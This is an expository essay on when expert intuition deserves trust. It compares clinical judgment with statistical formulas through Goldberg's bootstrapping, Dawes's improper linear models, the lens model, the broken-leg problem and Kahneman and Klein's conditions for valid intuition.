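The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Mind and World* (1994) that concepts are already at work in human perception, before anyone forms a judgment about what they see. Hubert Dreyfus attacked this view in a 2005 lecture, and they debated it for years. Roughly, Dreyfus argued that an expert performing fluently responds directly to what the situation calls for, without thinking of reasons, and that her skill breaks down if she starts to think about what she is doing. He concluded that concepts and reasons cannot be guiding her while she performs fluently. Gobet quotes his claim that a chess master asked to explain a move may fail to find a reasoned account of it "because there is none".

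McDowell replied that Dreyfus wrongly assumed people use concepts only when they step back to deliberate. On McDowell's view, a person can act on a reason without thinking about it, and can use concepts in the action itself. If someone stops her to ask why she did it, she can often answer straight away by putting into words what she was already doing.

Dreyfus and McDowell disagreed in the same way about Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who lost the ability to make easy throws to first base. Dreyfus thought Knoblauch failed because he had begun to think. McDowell accepted that attending to the mechanics of a throw can ruin it. But he denied that we can infer anything from this about the throws that went well, when Knoblauch could have known that he was throwing to first base.

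If McDowell is right, a nurse who mentions sick eyes in an interview may be expressing something that was already part of how she saw the baby. If Dreyfus is right, she responded to the baby without any such thought, and the interviewer helped her find a description later. Researchers can't tell from the interview which account is right, because she would say the same words in either case. The answer also matters little to a trainee, who can look for sick eyes either way. Whether the sign is useful depends on how often babies who have it turn out to be infected.

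### Why a list of cues is not enough

The nurses could put part of their judgment into words. At first they could say almost nothing about it, but the interviews produced cues that were missing from their textbooks. A trainee who memorised all of those cues would still lack much of what the nurses knew.

In a 1995 study, Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five less experienced ones about necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of a baby's bowel and kills 20 to 40 per cent of those who get it. Textbooks listed the signs but often did not separate the early ones from the late ones. The early signs, such as a swelling abdomen, are so common that a nurse who raised the alarm at each one would at some point raise it for nearly every baby in intensive care.

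From the interviews, Militello compiled some rules about how signs combine. When one or two early bowel signs appear, an experienced nurse begins to suspect the disease and looks for more evidence. If two or more occur with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she will usually call a doctor or the nurse in charge. Any late sign, such as a hard abdomen or visible blood in the stool, calls for immediate action. These rules resemble the extra rule for rash and fever in the invented illness, and they show that experts can sometimes state both the cues and how they combine.

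But before a nurse can use these rules, she has to decide whether a sign counts. Militello found that when something looked abnormal, experienced nurses searched the baby's chart for another explanation. A baby might be less active than yesterday because of a drug or a tiring procedure, and nobody could list every such explanation in advance. The nurses also tracked signs over time and read them in the context of the particular baby. So "less active" means less active than this baby usually is, which a nurse can judge only if she knows the baby.

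The importance of a cue can also change as an illness develops. Militello divided the nurses' accounts into 117 assessments and coded how worried the nurse was in each. Nurses mentioned a swelling abdomen in 29 per cent of assessments at the lowest level of concern, in about 45 per cent at the two middle levels and in only 19 per cent at the highest, perhaps because by then they had more obvious signs to mention. The percentages measure how often nurses mentioned a cue, not how much weight they gave it, which the nurses themselves might be unable to say.

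Some cues also mean little to anyone who has not seen them. A trainee needs an experienced nurse to point out examples of "sick eyes" before the phrase is much help, just as "the smell of oil starting to burn" means little to someone who has never cooked. The Dreyfus brothers said the same about aspects, and it is why the sepsis team in Cincinnati used ice and video instead of handing out a list.

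Militello was surprised to find few differences between her two groups of nurses. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn these strategies. Five less experienced nurses are too few to settle the matter, but her rules may cover what any competent nurse knows and leave out whatever the best ones add.

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, presented an interview technique called the critical decision method at a time when programmers were interviewing experts to get rules for their software. They recommended it for drawing up inventories of critical cues, but they also wrote that breaking expert performance into component skills cannot explain it, any more than grammar and vocabulary can explain how someone speaks a language fluently. The comparison also suggests why the inventories are worth having, since a dictionary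 helps people learn a foreign language even though memorising it would not make them fluent.

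## When a formula matches or beats the expert

A trainee who memorises a list of cues still has to decide how much each one matters for a particular baby. A formula gives every cue a fixed weight in advance. In 1954 Paul Meehl, the psychologist who collected the data Ganzach later reanalysed, reviewed about 20 studies comparing such formulas with the predictions of trained people, mostly clinical psychologists. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success and violent behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

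Meehl called informal prediction "clinical" and prediction by formula "statistical". A clinician may still use test scores, and a formula may include a clinician's ratings.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians in predicting human health and behaviour. The formula did clearly better in 63 studies and the clinician in 8, while the other 65 showed no real difference. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

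Nearly half the studies were ties, so the usual summary that formulas beat experts is a little too strong. But a tie is still a problem for the view that good judgment must be holistic, because a fixed rule over separately scored cues did as well as a trained person. The expert and the formula may have reached the same accuracy with different judgments. If a clinician and a formula are each correct for 70 of the same 100 patients, they could disagree about as many as 60.

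### Clinicians against models of themselves

Researchers normally set a formula's weights from records of past outcomes, but these records often don't exist. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, imagines a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally finds out what happened to a caller. Goldberg's solution was to take the weights from the psychologist's own judgments. A researcher asks him to rate many cases, finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts his ratings, and uses that sum in his place. This sum is a model of the judge, and psychologists call the procedure bootstrapping.

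The model contains only what the judge's ratings reveal, but it could still improve on him because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same caller differently on two days, which can only make his ratings less accurate. The model always gives the same answer to the same case, so it gains accuracy by removing this inconsistency, but it loses accuracy by leaving out anything the judge knows that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg wanted to know which effect is larger.

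He used Meehl's data, in which 29 clinicians judged 861 patients from test profiles of 11 scores each. Meehl had chosen the task of telling psychotic from neurotic patients because psychologists believed that the scores had to be read as a pattern and that adding them up would work badly. Holistic judgment therefore seemed to have a good chance of beating a formula on this task.

The typical clinician's ratings correlated with the patients' actual diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's at 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they came from. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the number as 26, but Goldberg's table shows 25. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 per cent were still more accurate than their clinicians.

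The improvement was small, and at one of the seven hospitals and clinics the patients came from, the typical clinician did noticeably better than the model, at 0.20 against 0.13. Clinicians could also reduce inconsistency without a model. When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient, the average correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, which was better than the typical model. Averaging takes far more work, because every clinician has to rate every patient.

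When outcomes are known, a formula can do even better. One that simply added three of the 11 scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best clinician.

### When a judge beats her own model

An equation from the 1960s shows exactly when a judge will be more accurate than a model of her. It belongs to psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of how people judge things they can't observe directly. In the lens model, a judgment and an outcome are both related to the same cues. For example, a baby's colour affects how worried the nurse is, and it is also related to whether the baby has an infection.

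Researchers find the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the judgments, and another that best predicts the outcomes. The judge's accuracy is then:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every term is a correlation:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgments and the outcomes.
- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes. The "e" stands for environment.
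- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her judgments. The "s" stands for subject.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when she weights the cues much as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

C measures valid knowledge that the linear formula misses. Suppose a clinician rates a patient as sicker than her own weighted sum predicts, and the patient turns out sicker than the best weighted sum predicts. If this happens regularly, C is above zero. She may have noticed how two cues combine, or be using a cue that the researchers left out.

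The model of the judge is itself a weighted sum, so a weighted sum predicts its output perfectly. Its Rs is 1, the second half of the equation becomes zero, and its accuracy is G × Re.

Suppose G, Re and Rs are all 0.8 and C is 0.1. Both square roots are then 0.6. The judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, plus 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036, for a total of about 0.55. The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For the judge to beat the model, the second term would have to exceed 0.128, which requires a C above about 0.36. So the judge can have knowledge that the model lacks and still be less accurate.

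Goldberg's figures allow the same calculation for real clinicians. The last row of the table is worked out from his averages.

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judgments | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| C needed to match the model | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The typical clinician knew something that the weighted sum missed, but not enough to make up for being inconsistent. Averaging the clinicians' judgments removed most of the inconsistency and kept the extra knowledge they shared, so the averaged judgments were more accurate than a model of them. The clinicians who believed that a weighted sum missed something in a profile were right, but it missed only a little, and a clinician working alone usually didn't benefit from knowing it.

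*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55. G averaged 0.81, Re 0.79, Rs 0.80 and C only 0.05, and these values are close to those in the invented case. The models of the judges had an average accuracy of 0.64. This figure is G × Re calculated from each study's existing data, so it probably overstates the models' accuracy slightly. A fair test would use new cases, as Goldberg's did.

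C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in tasks with novices. With each group's other averages, the equation suggests that experts would need a C of about 0.23 to match their models, and novices about 0.39. Experts thus come much closer to matching their models, which fits Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that bootstrapping helps less when judges have more expertise. But experts were no more accurate than novices overall, perhaps because their tasks were somewhat less predictable.

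These comparisons are rough. Karelaia and Hogarth counted C as zero for the many laboratory papers that did not report it, which may have lowered the figure for novices in particular. Only 48 of the tasks came from field studies. Another review, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, objects that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for flaws such as measurement error. Forcing outcomes into two categories, such as psychotic or neurotic for Goldberg's patients, can also distort a correlation.

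### Almost any sensible weights will do

Kahneman and Klein say that the only plausible explanation for Goldberg's result is that inconsistency seriously damages human judgment. On this view, the clinician has a good policy for weighing the cues but applies it inconsistently, while the model applies it the same way every time. The psychologist Robyn Dawes saw that this explanation needed another test. If the clinician's policy matters, a model with the clinician's weights should be more accurate than one with random weights.

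Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan made 10,000 random models for each of several tasks. They put the cues on a common scale and gave each weight the right sign, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour, but chose its size at random. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. Dawes calls such models improper, because nobody has chosen their weights to fit the outcomes as well as possible. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

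| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

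In the first four tasks, the random models were about as accurate as the models of the judges, or more accurate. The judges' sense of how much each cue mattered had added almost nothing. Inconsistency can still explain why people do worse than a formula, but a formula could do better than the judges without using their weights for the cues.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues usually rank cases in much the same way. Suppose two cues are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If one formula gives the first cue twice the weight of the second, while another does the reverse, their results still correlate at 0.80. The correlation is higher if the cues tend to rise and fall together, as grades and test scores do.

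Equal weights can be more accurate than weights fitted to real outcomes. A fitted formula partly reflects chance patterns in the data used to fit it, and Dawes says researchers need 15 or 20 cases for every cue before fitted weights do better on new cases. When the formulas predicted students' grades, the correlation with actual grades was 0.57 for fitted weights tested on new cases and 0.60 for equal weights.

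Some rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look. The professors rated graduate students at the University of Oregon, and the judges were the committee that had admitted those students. The committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. All 23 had also been good enough to get in, so there was less difference between them to detect. According to Goldberg, the figures for the ellipses come from a single participant.

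Dawes knew of only one published study in which the experts beat the models of them, and it shows how much a model's accuracy depends on preparing the cues. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to say which of 60 firms had gone bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios the officers had requested. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms and the models of them about 72 per cent. But some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which can distort a weighted sum. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72 per cent of the models did better than their officers. Dawes pointed out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly.

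### Predicting a judge who does not add

Experts may be doing something other than adding up points badly, even when a formula that adds up points matches or beats them. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers gave each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and greyness. They multiplied these cues in pairs and added the three products. A participant who had learned the rule perfectly would have been multiplying, yet simply adding the cues with equal weights gave results that correlated with the true values at 0.97.

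Multiplying and adding give similar results because both go up when any cue goes up. The rule gives 12 for cues of 2, 2 and 2, and 11 for cues of 1, 2 and 3. Both sets add up to 6, so a formula that only adds would treat the two ellipses as equal and be nearly right.

The same thing would happen with the invented illness, in which a rash and a fever together are far more dangerous than either alone. Suppose a doctor has learned every risk in that table exactly. If the eight kinds of patient are equally common, the best weighted sum of rash, fever and age has a correlation of 0.84 with her judgments. A researcher could easily take this as evidence that she adds up symptoms. But the sum gives an older patient with neither symptom a risk of about minus 4 in 100 and ranks him below a younger patient with only a fever, while the doctor knows that the older patient is at greater risk.

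This example also complicates the meaning of Rs, which Karelaia and Hogarth call consistency. The doctor gives the same answer to the same case every time, but her Rs is only 0.84 because she follows a rule that isn't a sum. A low Rs can therefore mean that a judge is erratic or that she is following a rule more complicated than a sum. Researchers have to show the judge the same cases twice to tell which. If we score this doctor against the true risks, her C is 1, and she is far more accurate than her model.

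Hoffman called his equations "paramorphic" because they can simulate a judge's decisions even if she isn't calculating a weighted sum. The success of formulas is therefore poor evidence against Klein's account of recognition, or even the Dreyfus brothers' account. It does count against the claim that a judgment reached as a whole must be more accurate than a weighted sum.

### What the formula takes from the expert

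Before a formula can be used, someone has to decide which cues to include and how to score them. Dawes thought that expertise lay in these two steps, and that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He and Corrigan wrote that the whole trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

His best example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined a tissue sample from each patient, scored several of its features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined the doctors' own scores for the separate features did predict survival, so the scores contained useful information that the doctors had failed to use in their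 overall ratings.

However, Einhorn had asked the doctors to rate severity, which is not quite the same as predicting survival. This difference may explain some of the failure, since the formula's weights were fitted to survival and the doctors' impressions were not. Even so, the study's result is hard to explain if an expert's overall impression contains everything the expert knows.

An equal-weights formula depends on knowing whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, which is also a form of expertise. A doctor who built such a formula for newborns from experience with adults would get some of the neonatal nurses' cues backwards, and applying the formula consistently would not correct the error.

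Finding the cues can matter more than weighing them. In some of the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, researchers gave judges a score for each cue. In others, judges had to work out the scores or even the cues themselves. In tasks with more than three cues, average accuracy was 0.46 when researchers supplied the scores and 0.62 when judges had to find them. These were different tasks, so another difference between them could explain the gap. But C was also higher when judges found their own cues, which suggests that they used information missing from the researchers' formulas.

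In most contests between formulas and experts, someone has already chosen the cues and turned them into numbers, so the formula and the expert compete only at combining them. People seem to be worst at that part of the job. Such a contest would not have measured the captain's skill in noticing the quiet during the basement fire.

### The broken leg

Sometimes a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a sociologist whose equation gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Nobody sensible would keep trusting the equation after hearing from the professor's doctor that the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be worth including in a formula about going to the cinema, and no list of such exceptions could be complete.

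Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, and it is a good argument for letting experts overrule a formula. But experts tend to find too many exceptions. Suppose a formula gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and five of its 30 mistakes involve a decisive fact that an expert would notice. If she overrules the formula in just those five cases, the total rises to 75. Suppose she also overrules it in 20 other cases that seem exceptional to her, and the formula was right about 14 of them. She corrects six mistakes but introduces 14, so the total falls to 67, three fewer than the formula gets right on its own.

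An expert therefore needs a strict standard for what counts as a broken leg. Anyone can check the professor's injury, and its effect on his evening is obvious. Nobody else can check an expert's feeling that this patient is somehow different, and it isn't obvious how that difference would affect the outcome.

People also judge a formula harshly when it makes a mistake that a person would not have made. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis but stopped using it because it made obvious errors. Clinicians were less accurate than the formula in Goldberg's data. But the staff's complaint has some merit, because a formula can be more accurate on average and still make the mistakes that do the most harm.

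We can't tell from the correlations in these studies whether that is so. Karelaia and Hogarth note that in the lens model, errors in either direction count as equally bad. A rare event, however serious, also has little effect on a correlation. If one fire in a thousand has a hidden source beneath the floor, a captain who recognises it and one who misses it but survives will have almost the same correlation over a career.

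### Hiring and the overall impression

Employers often read a candidate's test scores, interview notes and references and then form an overall impression. They could instead score each of these and add up the scores. In 2013, industrial psychologists pooled studies of hiring and university admissions and found that adding up the scores worked better. The totals had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for overall judgments. The judges did worse even when they knew the job and the organisation well.

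A correlation of 0.44 still leaves most of the differences in employees' performance unexplained. The measure of performance was often a supervisor's rating, which is itself an overall impression. So the studies show that adding up scores predicts a supervisor's opinion of someone well, but that opinion may not match how well the person does the job.

In 1955, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training by watching them in field tests and interviewing them. He felt sure he knew how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he was just as confident when he assessed the next candidate. He later called this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity.

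*Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) describes how Daniel Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interview for combat recruits. Interviewers had to ask factual questions about six traits, such as sociability and a sense of responsibility, and score each trait before going on to the next. They complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he had them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. The sum of the six trait scores predicted soldiers' later performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the overall score did just as well as the sum, so he gave the two equal weight.

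This suggests that an overall impression can be useful if interviewers form it after scoring the parts. But the interviewers had just written down six scores when they closed their eyes, so their impression may have been little more than a rough average of those scores. To find out whether it added anything, someone would have to check whether it improved predictions among recruits with the same six scores.

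Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned the idea into a general method in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). They call it the mediating assessments protocol and recommend it for decisions such as whether to buy a company:

1. Before looking at the evidence, the people in charge list the few qualities that matter most to the decision.
2. They have each quality assessed separately on the basis of facts, if possible by people who don't know the other scores.
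3. They discuss the decision as a whole only when all the scores are in. They may then use their intuition and don't have to follow the average.

The order is meant to prevent an early impression from influencing later ones. A manager who likes a company's founder may otherwise read its accounts more generously. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony argue mainly from research on structured interviews, which is reasonable but doesn't test the protocol itself. Goldberg's and Dawes's results give most reason to doubt the last step, since it brings back the inconsistency that a formula would remove. But that step also lets the decision-maker respond to a broken leg, or any other rare fact that the scores miss. An organisation could test whether the last step improves its decisions by recording the average of the scores each time and later checking whether the average or the final decision did better.

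An earlier case from Denver shows that separating the parts of a judgment can help even when no one combines them by intuition. In 1974, the city's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents said the bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side brought in its own ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets, and much of the quarrel came from mixing up what people wanted a bullet to do with what each bullet did. Dawes describes how two psychologists, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, then asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point mattered, so the psychologists weighted the points equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than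 the one the police were using, and the city adopted it.

But scoring the parts first does not suit every expert. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from a written list of the features in each photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors were more accurate when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list, whether they saw it alone or before the photograph. The list was accurate, but only some of the features mattered, and the experienced doctors already knew where to look. The protocol might avoid this problem by letting experts examine a case in their own way before they score its parts, but then an early overall impression could influence the scores.

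## When expert intuition deserves trust

The research on formulas, read alone, might support replacing experts wherever possible, while the interviews with fire commanders might support letting them decide. Kahneman and Klein came from opposite sides and worked together for several years to find out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They largely agreed, and subtitled their 2009 paper "A Failure to Disagree".

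Kahneman and Klein found that their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed hearing about bureaucratic procedures that failed. They also came from traditions with different standards. Klein's colleagues usually compare a professional with the best people in her field, while Kahneman's compare her with a formula that makes the best use of the same information. A clinician can judge better than any novice and still do worse than a formula, so both traditions could be right about her.

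### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein accept Simon's view that intuition is recognition, and they argue that recognition becomes a skill only under two conditions:

- The environment has valid cues, meaning cues with a stable relationship to what happens next or to the results of possible actions.
- The person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

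Valid cues can still leave a lot of uncertainty. A skilled poker player learns to recognise favourable bets, but she loses many of them. Suppose she makes even-money bets that she has a 60 per cent chance of winning. After ten bets, there is about a one-in-six chance that she has lost more bets than she has won. After a hundred, that chance is below 2 per cent. She can therefore learn to play well, but only over many hands, and she would be wrong to change her strategy after every loss.

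### How the conditions fail

Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bid up its price. But Larrick and Feiler point out that valuing a company is a different task from predicting changes in its share price. An analyst can value a company well, because earnings and similar cues are informative, and still have no idea whether the share price will rise next month.

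They give a similar example from American football. Players whom professional teams pick early in the annual draft tend to have better careers, so the teams' scouts can judge talent. Yet no team consistently picks better than the others, because they all employ good scouts. Similar performance among experts therefore doesn't prove that they lack skill.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment wicked if people are likely to learn wrong intuitions from it. His best-known example is a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he gave patients the disease he had predicted. Because his predictions kept coming true, more experience would only have made him more confident in his intuition.

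Larrick and Feiler use "wicked" more broadly, to include feedback that is late, ambiguous or incomplete. For example, a manager learns how well the people she hired perform, but not how well the people she rejected would have performed. Suppose she hires the 20 applicants out of 100 with the firmest handshakes, and 16 of them do well. If 64 of the 80 she rejected would also have done well, handshake firmness did not predict performance, but she sees only that 80 per cent of her hires succeeded.

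Sometimes the cues are valid and the feedback is good, but the expert has seen too few cases of the relevant kind. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel structure has unexpectedly lost its protection from heat, a situation that years of fighting house fires would not have prepared them for.

A single job can include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Kahneman and Klein call real skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others "fractionated expertise", and they believe that most professions are like this. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing accounts receivable (money that customers owe a firm) but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. One plausible reason is that auditors eventually find out whether customers paid but may never find out about a fraud they missed. The example comes from a personal communication with the psychologist James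 Shanteau, so it is more an illustration than evidence. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, make a similar point about musicians, who may be good at sight-reading and poor at improvising.

Fractionated expertise also helps explain why competent people become overconfident. An intelligence analyst may often be right about what a government will do next week, and feel just as sure about what it will do over the next decade.

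### Shanteau's two lists

Before Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau tried to explain in *Competence in experts* (1992) why some researchers admired experts and others did not. He noticed that they had studied different kinds of experts. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on experts in more stable subjects, such as physics.

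Shanteau found evidence that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts performed well. He found that stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. He then looked for differences between the two groups' tasks.

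| Where experts tend to do well | Where experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Tasks repeat | Tasks are unique |
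| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
| Objective analysis is available | Only subjective analysis is available |
| Problems can be broken into parts | Problems cannot be broken into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

These features tend to occur together, so the lists can't show which of them matter. A grain inspector's work, for example, differs from a psychiatrist's on nearly all of them. Kahneman and Klein kept predictability, experience and feedback as their main conditions. They didn't require that the thing being judged stay the same, and firefighting suggests they were right, since a fire changes constantly but they still consider its cues fairly valid.

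### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein advise against judging an intuition by how sure the expert is, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel the same. They illustrate this with a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone immediately thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at top American universities got this wrong, as did about 90 per cent at some less selective ones, even though checking the answer takes only a few seconds.

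Confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and consistent evidence can still be unreliable. An analyst may feel surer when five informants repeat the same rumour than when two independent reports partly conflict.

Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. But when weather forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. Forecasters make forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right. An expert's confidence can therefore be informative if she works under the two conditions, but we can't use it to find out whether she does.

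Kahneman and Klein think experts can notice when a situation is abnormal, as the captain did in the basement fire, but that people are much worse at noticing when one of their own intuitions has a poor basis. This matters for the proposal to train intellectual humility. The cardiologist who consulted her junior colleague knew she couldn't make sense of the case, but she would have had no such warning if she had felt sure of a wrong diagnosis.

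### When to use a formula instead

Meehl's and Grove's reviews found that formulas usually match or beat clinicians. Kahneman and Klein think this applies mainly to low-validity environments, where cues predict outcomes only weakly. People have trouble detecting weak cues and using them consistently, while a statistical analysis can do both. Kahneman and Klein recommend formulas for approving personal loans, where few borrowers default and the warning signs are faint.

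They also expect formulas to outperform people when validity is very high. A person could do such a predictable task almost perfectly, but her attention sometimes lapses. Their example is the automatic trains at airports. Between these extremes, they think a person with enough practice and good feedback will normally find any cue that is simple and strong. Libby's bank loan officers may be an exception, since a single ratio would have outperformed them.

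Building a formula also has conditions, which Klein's colleagues emphasise:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable and measurable outcome
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost
- a low risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete

Even then, Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise the formula, while warning that people become less vigilant when a machine is in charge.

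### A test for trusting an intuition

Kahneman and Klein's argument can serve as a series of questions about a particular judgment:

1. What exactly is the expert judging? "Is this baby getting an infection?" is a better starting point than "Is she a good nurse?"
2. Do any cues have a stable relationship to the outcome?
3. Has she made this judgment many times, in varied cases?
4. Did she find out soon and clearly whether she was right, including about the cases she dismissed? Could her own actions have made her predictions come true?
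5. Does the present case resemble those she learned from?
6. If the answer to any of questions 2 to 5 is no, is there a formula, or does everyone have to accept more uncertainty?

The list doesn't include her confidence. The fifth question is the hardest to answer. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* (Robinson et al., 2022) criticises one established way of measuring expertise for lacking a theory of when two real-world problems count as similar, and Kahneman and Klein don't supply one either.

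An experienced neonatal nurse does well by this standard when she suspects an early infection. The illness produces early signs, she sees many babies, and blood tests or the baby's condition usually show within days whether she was right. If she misses an infection, the baby becomes visibly ill, so she learns about her misses as well as her false alarms. The feedback is imperfect, because a doctor may act on her warning and give antibiotics, and then nobody can be sure what would have happened without them. But her worry is a good reason to order a test, which does little harm if she is wrong.

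Advice on major life choices does much worse. Suppose a career adviser has a strong feeling that a lawyer should retrain as a teacher. The adviser may have had hundreds of clients but heard from few of them ten years later, and perhaps mostly from the grateful ones. The lawyer might be glad of the change after two years and regret it after ten, and her husband might disagree with her both times. Nobody will see how her life would have gone if she had stayed. Larrick and Feiler point out that people often get only one try at a big decision, so the lawyer can't learn from repetition. A formula wouldn't solve the problem, because it also needs an agreed measure of success. The adviser may still be skilled at parts of the task, such as predicting whether the lawyer will get onto a training course, and she has most reason to trust him on those parts.

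### Political forecasts

Kahneman and Klein classed long-term political forecasts with stock picking, with a validity of roughly zero. Their evidence was a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which, by their account, experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. They concluded that such forecasting was impossible. They also asked how different the twentieth century would have been if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

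In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that people have often exaggerated how badly those experts did. Their forecasts mostly covered the next one to five years. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and often simple extrapolation too, but they did better than chance. The earlier study had no data on whether anyone could forecast further ahead.

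Later tournaments gave better evidence about short horizons. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran contests in which volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, mostly within the next year. An interview, *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, credits his Good Judgment Project with identifying what the best forecasters and teams had in common. The project called its most accurate volunteers superforecasters, and most of them stayed near the top in later years, which would be very unlikely by luck alone. Short-range political questions therefore have some valid cues. But superforecasters looked up past frequencies, argued with teammates and revised their estimates, so their success shows little about whether to trust a quick intuition.

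Tetlock and colleagues studied long-range forecasting by scoring forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about what would happen within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, forecasters judged which countries would officially become nuclear powers. In 1997 they also judged where borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 0.7 for an event that happens scores 0.09.

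| Subject | Specialists' average score | Other forecasters' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists beat both the other forecasters and a rule that predicted the average rate of change. On average, they gave Pakistan a 71 per cent chance over 25 years, compared with the others' 51 per cent, and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. They did slightly worse than the others on Iran, giving it 52 per cent compared with the others' 46.

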